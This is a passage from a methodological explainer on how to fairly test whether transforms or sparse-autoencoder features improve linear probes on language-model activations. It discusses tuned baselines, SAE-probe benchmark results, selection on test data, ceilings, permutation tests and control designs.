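| A's probe for a correlated property, such as topic | The models share that property, not the concept |
| A's probe tested on reviews from other sources | The probe detects a quirk of one dataset |

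The first two comparisons need many repetitions. Roger's experiments showed that random directions can do surprisingly well, so a single draw that happens to do poorly could make a transferred probe look unusually good. All of these comparisons should also include a probe trained directly on B, to show how much of the available accuracy the transfer recovered.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret. If the articles hardly vary in sentiment, A's scores on them mostly reflect other things, and the map can't learn the relevant direction even if both models represent sentiment in the same way. Refitting the map on unlabelled reviews would help show whether the choice of texts caused the failure. If the transfer then works, B represents sentiment in a linearly readable form, and the articles may have been the wrong texts for finding it.

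## Strong baselines, uncertainty and combining the controls

A gain is measured against the no-transform baseline, so a badly trained baseline can produce one even if the transform does nothing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a median AUC of 0.814 for its own linear probe on 12 datasets, using the language model Gemma-2-9B. (AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Logistic regression, which is also linear, had scored 0.944 in an earlier study on the same datasets and model. One of the paper's new designs scored 0.969, which is 0.155 above the weaker linear probe and 0.025 above the stronger one. The paper used the stronger one as its reference.

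To tune two arms equally, researchers should run the same search separately for each, because the best settings may differ. The search should select the penalty, layer and way of combining tokens on validation data, with a similar number of attempts per arm. If the best value lies at the edge of the range searched, the range was too narrow.

With very few labels, even this may be impossible. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam and honesty detectors on as few as one positive example and couldn't spare any for validation. For their main results they fixed C at 1.0 for both raw and SAE probes, which probably handicaps one of them. They also found that training on 1,750 negative examples, instead of as many negatives as positives, raised the AUC of the five best spam probes by 0.045 on average when there were ten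 or fewer positives. If only one arm of a study got the extra negatives, researchers could easily mistake this gain for an effect of the transform.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with tuned baselines on 113 yes/no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. Most experiments used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,024 training examples and an average of 1,945 test examples.

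The baseline probes were of five kinds: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and small neural networks. Each had ten candidate settings. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE units that best separated the classes. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million units.

The team asked whether someone who already has the baselines would benefit from adding SAE probes, a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the baseline with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. Then they added the SAE probes to the set and chose again. Suppose the best baseline is logistic regression, with a validation AUC of 0.85 and a test AUC of 0.84, and an SAE probe scores 0.86 and 0.82. The SAE probe would be chosen for its higher validation AUC, and the recorded test AUC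 would fall by 0.02.

| Regime | What the team varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Best method with and without SAE probes | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; slightly lower average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Same | No meaningful average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Same | No meaningful average improvement |
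| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful average improvement |
| Distribution shift | Altered test inputs on 8 tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Often worse |

The last two regimes use a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resemble the test data. In one failure under distribution shift, a single SAE unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on the original texts but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it responded to the English words and didn't fire on the French ones.

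The main results held on Llama-3.1-8B with a different SAE. Across eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but not significantly.

Some of the team's choices favoured the SAEs and others the baselines. They chose which SAEs to use partly by test AUC, which they acknowledge is a slight leak in the SAEs' favour. But they stopped at 128 units, although scores on almost all tasks kept rising up to 512, the most they tried. They also chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there.

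### How the early wins shrank

Kantamneni and Engels first reported in a post that SAE probes were a useful addition. Across more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of labels flipped, they won on at least 40% of datasets, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels. Kantamneni and Engels later added a note to the post calling their new results "substantially more negative".

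A 27% win rate is weak evidence, since two equally good methods would each win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. The wins help in practice only if one can predict where they will occur. Subhash and Josh explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that some of the excitement about noisy datasets came from taking the highest test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably pick the better method. The clearest wins under label noise were also on one type of task, the 21 that involve detecting whether a text contains a certain phrase.

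Another apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probes more of the text. With only the last token, they won on 2.2% of datasets. When the team took each SAE unit's highest value over all tokens, the rate rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The team then added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, and gave both sides the option of using the last token or the whole text. The rate fell to 8.7%. The paper mentions 60 datasets, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the fall amounts to about five datasets.

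SAEs also seemed better for finding faults in datasets. One SAE unit responded mostly to punctuation, but it separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. The team then ran the ordinary logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most to punctuation. The SAE had made the fault easier to notice, partly because public tools for browsing SAE units already exist.

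Three language models voted on the correct labels for a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the team tested the probes on the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label. A single SAE unit did much better than logistic regression on those sentences, but the two were about equally accurate on all the sentences. Selecting sentences because their original labels look wrong gives an advantage to any classifier that fits those labels less closely.

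### Replies and later results

One reader objected to using the same layer for every task. If a model represents a concept cleanly at layer 12, an SAE at layer 20 may have no unit for it, while an ordinary probe there can still combine many weakly related directions. The reply was that this does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but probably doesn't make a big difference. Letting each method choose from several layers would show how much difference it makes.

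Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had found that SAE classifiers beat probes on the last token's activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They note that the two papers also differ in models, data, unit selection and classifiers, so they don't attribute the whole disagreement to the choice of baseline.

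*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports the most interesting result in favour of SAE probes. The task was to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including probes that weight tokens by attention, and lost less accuracy on real messages.

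Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs: a larger shift between training and test data, an SAE with fewer units, labels for individual tokens, and Japanese text. The Japanese text may matter because the SAE was trained on Japanese web text and the baseline was not. On English alone, the SAE probes did not beat probes on raw activations. Fitting principal components on the same web text would give the baseline that data too.

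The choice of classifier may matter too. Goodfire tried three kinds and kept the best for each representation. Random forest was best for SAE units and XGBoost for raw activations. Both use decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time. This suits SAE units better than raw activations, whose single coordinates seldom correspond to a concept. Kantamneni's team had found that logistic regression was the best baseline, so it is a little surprising that XGBoost outperformed it here, and the logistic regression might have been poorly tuned.

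Most other results favour ordinary probes. Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes detected harmful intent better than SAE probes, though the team had used SAEs to remove spurious patterns from the data, which may have helped the linear probes. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the one with 113 datasets, so the two aren't fully independent. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes a training method that improves SAE probes under distribution shift, but probes on raw activations still did better.

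*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data, so the true features are known. Logistic regression reached a mean F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. This suggests that noisy benchmarks aren't the only reason SAEs do worse than logistic probes. However, the probes were trained on the true feature labels, which weren't used to train the SAE.

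### Choosing the winner on test data

Suppose a researcher tries ten transforms that each have a true accuracy of 79%. On 2,000 test reviews, each measured score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be 1.4 points too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because all ten share the same test reviews, but it always favours the arm with more candidates. The same applies to choosing the best layer, random seed or number of units by test score.

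Selection can also distort validation scores. Suppose 16,384 units each fire on a random half of all reviews, regardless of sentiment. With ten labelled reviews, about 32 of these units will match the labels perfectly, directly or in reverse. If a researcher picks those units using all ten labels and then cross-validates the probe, the probe will score perfectly on the held-out reviews too. To avoid this, she has to repeat the selection within each training fold, as the experiments in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* do. That study also removed test texts that appeared in the training set.

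Selecting on one benchmark and reporting on another avoids the problem. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes for sentence structure predict how well 32 language models handle grammar. They picked each model's layer by the probe's score on one test set, then applied the probe to a separate grammar benchmark. Picking the layer this way may inflate the score on the first test set, but the grammar benchmark had no influence on the choice.

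### Ceilings

If the baseline already scores 99%, no transform can add more than one percentage point. In the 113-dataset study, ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 1.000 on several phrase-detection tasks, so SAE probes couldn't beat it there. Such tasks contribute to a low win rate.

Validation scores can reach a ceiling too. With 4 to 12 training examples, the team held out two at a time, and an AUC computed on one positive and one negative example can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Many methods had perfect validation scores at these sizes, and the team broke ties in favour of the SAE, so the frequent choice of SAE probes there isn't evidence that they scored higher than other methods.

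Training scores are even less informative. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples of all 148 tested concepts because the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples. Changing the metric sometimes reveals room for improvement. The logistic probes in *SynthSAEBench* had a mean AUC of 0.9999, but their F1 score could still improve.

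### Random draws and shuffled runs

A score depends on the random seed of the transform, the sample of training labels and the sample of test examples. Repeating a run with new seeds measures only the variation due to the seed. Tyagi and Heimersheim reshuffled their data splits with every seed, which covers more of the variation. Large collections of tasks also provide less evidence than their size suggests. The 21 phrase-detection tasks, for instance, are too similar to count as 21 independent tests.

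Shuffled-target runs allow a test that makes few assumptions. Train the transform on m different shuffles, and let b be the number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real one. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

The added ones count the real run. If the pairing of inputs and targets made no difference, the real run would be one of 1 + m interchangeable runs and would have a 1/(1 + m) chance of scoring highest. With 19 shuffles, p therefore cannot be less than 0.05, however much better the real transform scores. If one of the 19 beats it, p is 0.10.

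Every shuffled run has to repeat the whole procedure, including tuning and the choice of layer. If the real score is the best of five seeds, each shuffled score must also be the best of five.

Testing many tasks requires many more shuffles. Agarwal and colleagues tested 13 grammatical phenomena with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12, and so on. A permutation test would need 259 shuffles to reach the first threshold. Only one phenomenon showed a significant correlation. But on one of the benchmark's individual tasks, a control probe trained to recover word similarity, which has little to do with sentence structure, also correlated strongly with performance. One significant task among many is therefore weak support for an attribution claim.

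Other tests have similar limits. *SwordBench* (2026) compares probes on image models with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores. Some of its p-values for SAE probes are exactly 0.125, the lowest value the two-sided test can give with four pairs. If those comparisons used only four pairs, their p-values could not have been as low as 0.05, however badly the SAE probes did.

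For a linear map fitted by least squares, hundreds of shuffles take little compute, because the matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ stays the same and only the targets change. Fine-tuning a large encoder 19 times may take too much. With five shuffled runs, the lowest possible p is 0.17. Assuming that shuffled scores follow a normal distribution can give a smaller value. If the five average 73 with a standard deviation of 1, a real score of 79 gives a one-sided p of about 0.003, but five runs are too few to check the assumption.

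### Which control tests which explanation

| Rival explanation | Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear map changed the probe's penalty | Random map with the same singular values | Sizes of the stretches | Why the learned directions are better |
| Nonlinearity or width | Untrained transform of the same form | Encoder, width, probe | What training contributed |
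| Selecting units by label | Same selection from a random SAE | Number of units, labels | Whether a better metric would show a difference |
| Patterns in the inputs, without a trained encoder | Random encoder | Inputs, full training of the transform | Which part of the encoder's training matters |
| Extra examples or labels | Data-matched baseline | Inputs and labels available | Whether the target adds anything else |
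| Further training of any kind | Shuffled targets | Inputs, target values, number of updates | Whether another correct target would do |
| Any informative target | Substituted target | Inputs, training procedure | Whether a different substitute would do better |
| Unequal tuning | Same search for every arm | Number of attempts | Whether the range suits every arm |
| Selection on test data | Fresh test set | Finished probes | Whether the result carries over to other tasks |
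| Chance | Repeated runs, intervals, permutation test | The procedure | Any bias that every run shares |

The partly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues fall between the second and third rows because they keep the selection by label and randomise only some of the weights.

### A combined example

Suppose a researcher fits a nonlinear transform to brain recordings of people listening to stories, then trains a sentiment probe on film reviews. As the substituted target, she uses a text model's activations for the same stories. She uses the same stories, reviews and labels in all conditions and tunes each one equally. The probe scores 70% with no transform, 74% with a random one, 78% with the substituted target and 79% with the brain target.

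| Comparison | Gap | What it supports, if the gap is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Brain target − no transform | 9 | The transform helps this probe |
| Random − no transform | 4 | The transform's form alone gives some benefit |
| Brain target − random | 5 | Training the transform helped |
| Substituted − random | 4 | Training on a text model's activations helped too |
| Brain target − substituted | 1 | Brain recordings did slightly better than this substitute |

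Only the last gap bears on whether the gain is specific to brains. To judge it, the researcher should compare the two probes review by review. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of 2,000 test reviews, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, and the 95% interval is −0.4 to +2.4 points. She can say that the brain-trained transform improves the probe but, because this interval includes zero, not that brain recordings are better than a text model for training the transform.

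If we divide the 9 points into 4 for the form, 4 for any informative target and 1 for the brain, the size of each share depends on the order in which we add the parts, as with the extra labels in the earlier two-by-two example. The shares sum to 9, but this doesn't support the division, because successive differences always sum to the total. Suppose a linear transform scores 70% with random weights and 77% after training on the brain target. Training then adds 7 points to the linear transform and 5 to the nonlinear one, while nonlinearity adds 4 points before training and 2 after.

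The 1-point gap also doesn't show that the two targets provide the same information, since they may help with different reviews. If a transform trained on both targets scored 83%, each target would be adding something the other lacked, but if it scored 79%, the two would probably overlap almost completely.

If a shuffled-target control scores 73%, the 6-point gap below the brain target suggests that the correct pairing of stories and recordings matters. The shuffled transform still beats no transform by 3 points, so part of the gain doesn't need correct pairing. It scores about the same as the random transform, which suggests that training on mismatched recordings made little difference.

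If 19 shuffled runs all stayed below 79%, the researcher could report p = 0.05 for the pairing. The text-model transform, at 78%, would probably pass the same test against its own shuffled version, so passing is not evidence that the useful content is specific to brains.

### When only some controls are affordable

The tuned baseline comes first whatever the claim, because it usually takes the least work and can make the other comparisons unnecessary. In the EEG study described at the start, tuning the probes removed most of the gain without retraining the encoder. If the claim is only that the transform is useful, this baseline, a fresh test set and a few repeated runs are enough. The baseline may use whatever data a real user would have.

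Testing whether the transform learned something useful also requires a comparison with a random transform of the same form and width. This takes little compute because only the probe is trained. For a linear map, the random version should have the same singular values as the learned one. Fine-tuning has no direct equivalent of a random transform, but training on shuffled targets can be used instead, provided that the comparison also includes the original encoder.

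If the claim is about a specific target, as with "brain-like" or "human-like", one run with a good substitute target is more informative than many runs with shuffled targets. If the original target improves the probe no more than the substitute does, the specific claim is unsupported, regardless of the shuffled results. The substitute should be the strongest ordinary alternative, such as a text model for claims about meaning or a taxonomy for claims about human categories. If the transform's training also used labels related to the probe's task, a data-matched baseline should be run first, because the extra labels might explain the whole gain.

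When the budget is limited, it's better to run all the relevant controls on one encoder and two or three tasks than to run a single control on everything. One of the tasks should be one where the claim predicts no gain, such as predicting text length with a brain-tuned transform. If even this is too expensive, the claim can be narrowed to "tuning on brain recordings improved the probe", which doesn't require a control with a substituted target. A single shuffled run is still worth reporting as a check for gross errors, but its p-value can't be lower than 0.5.
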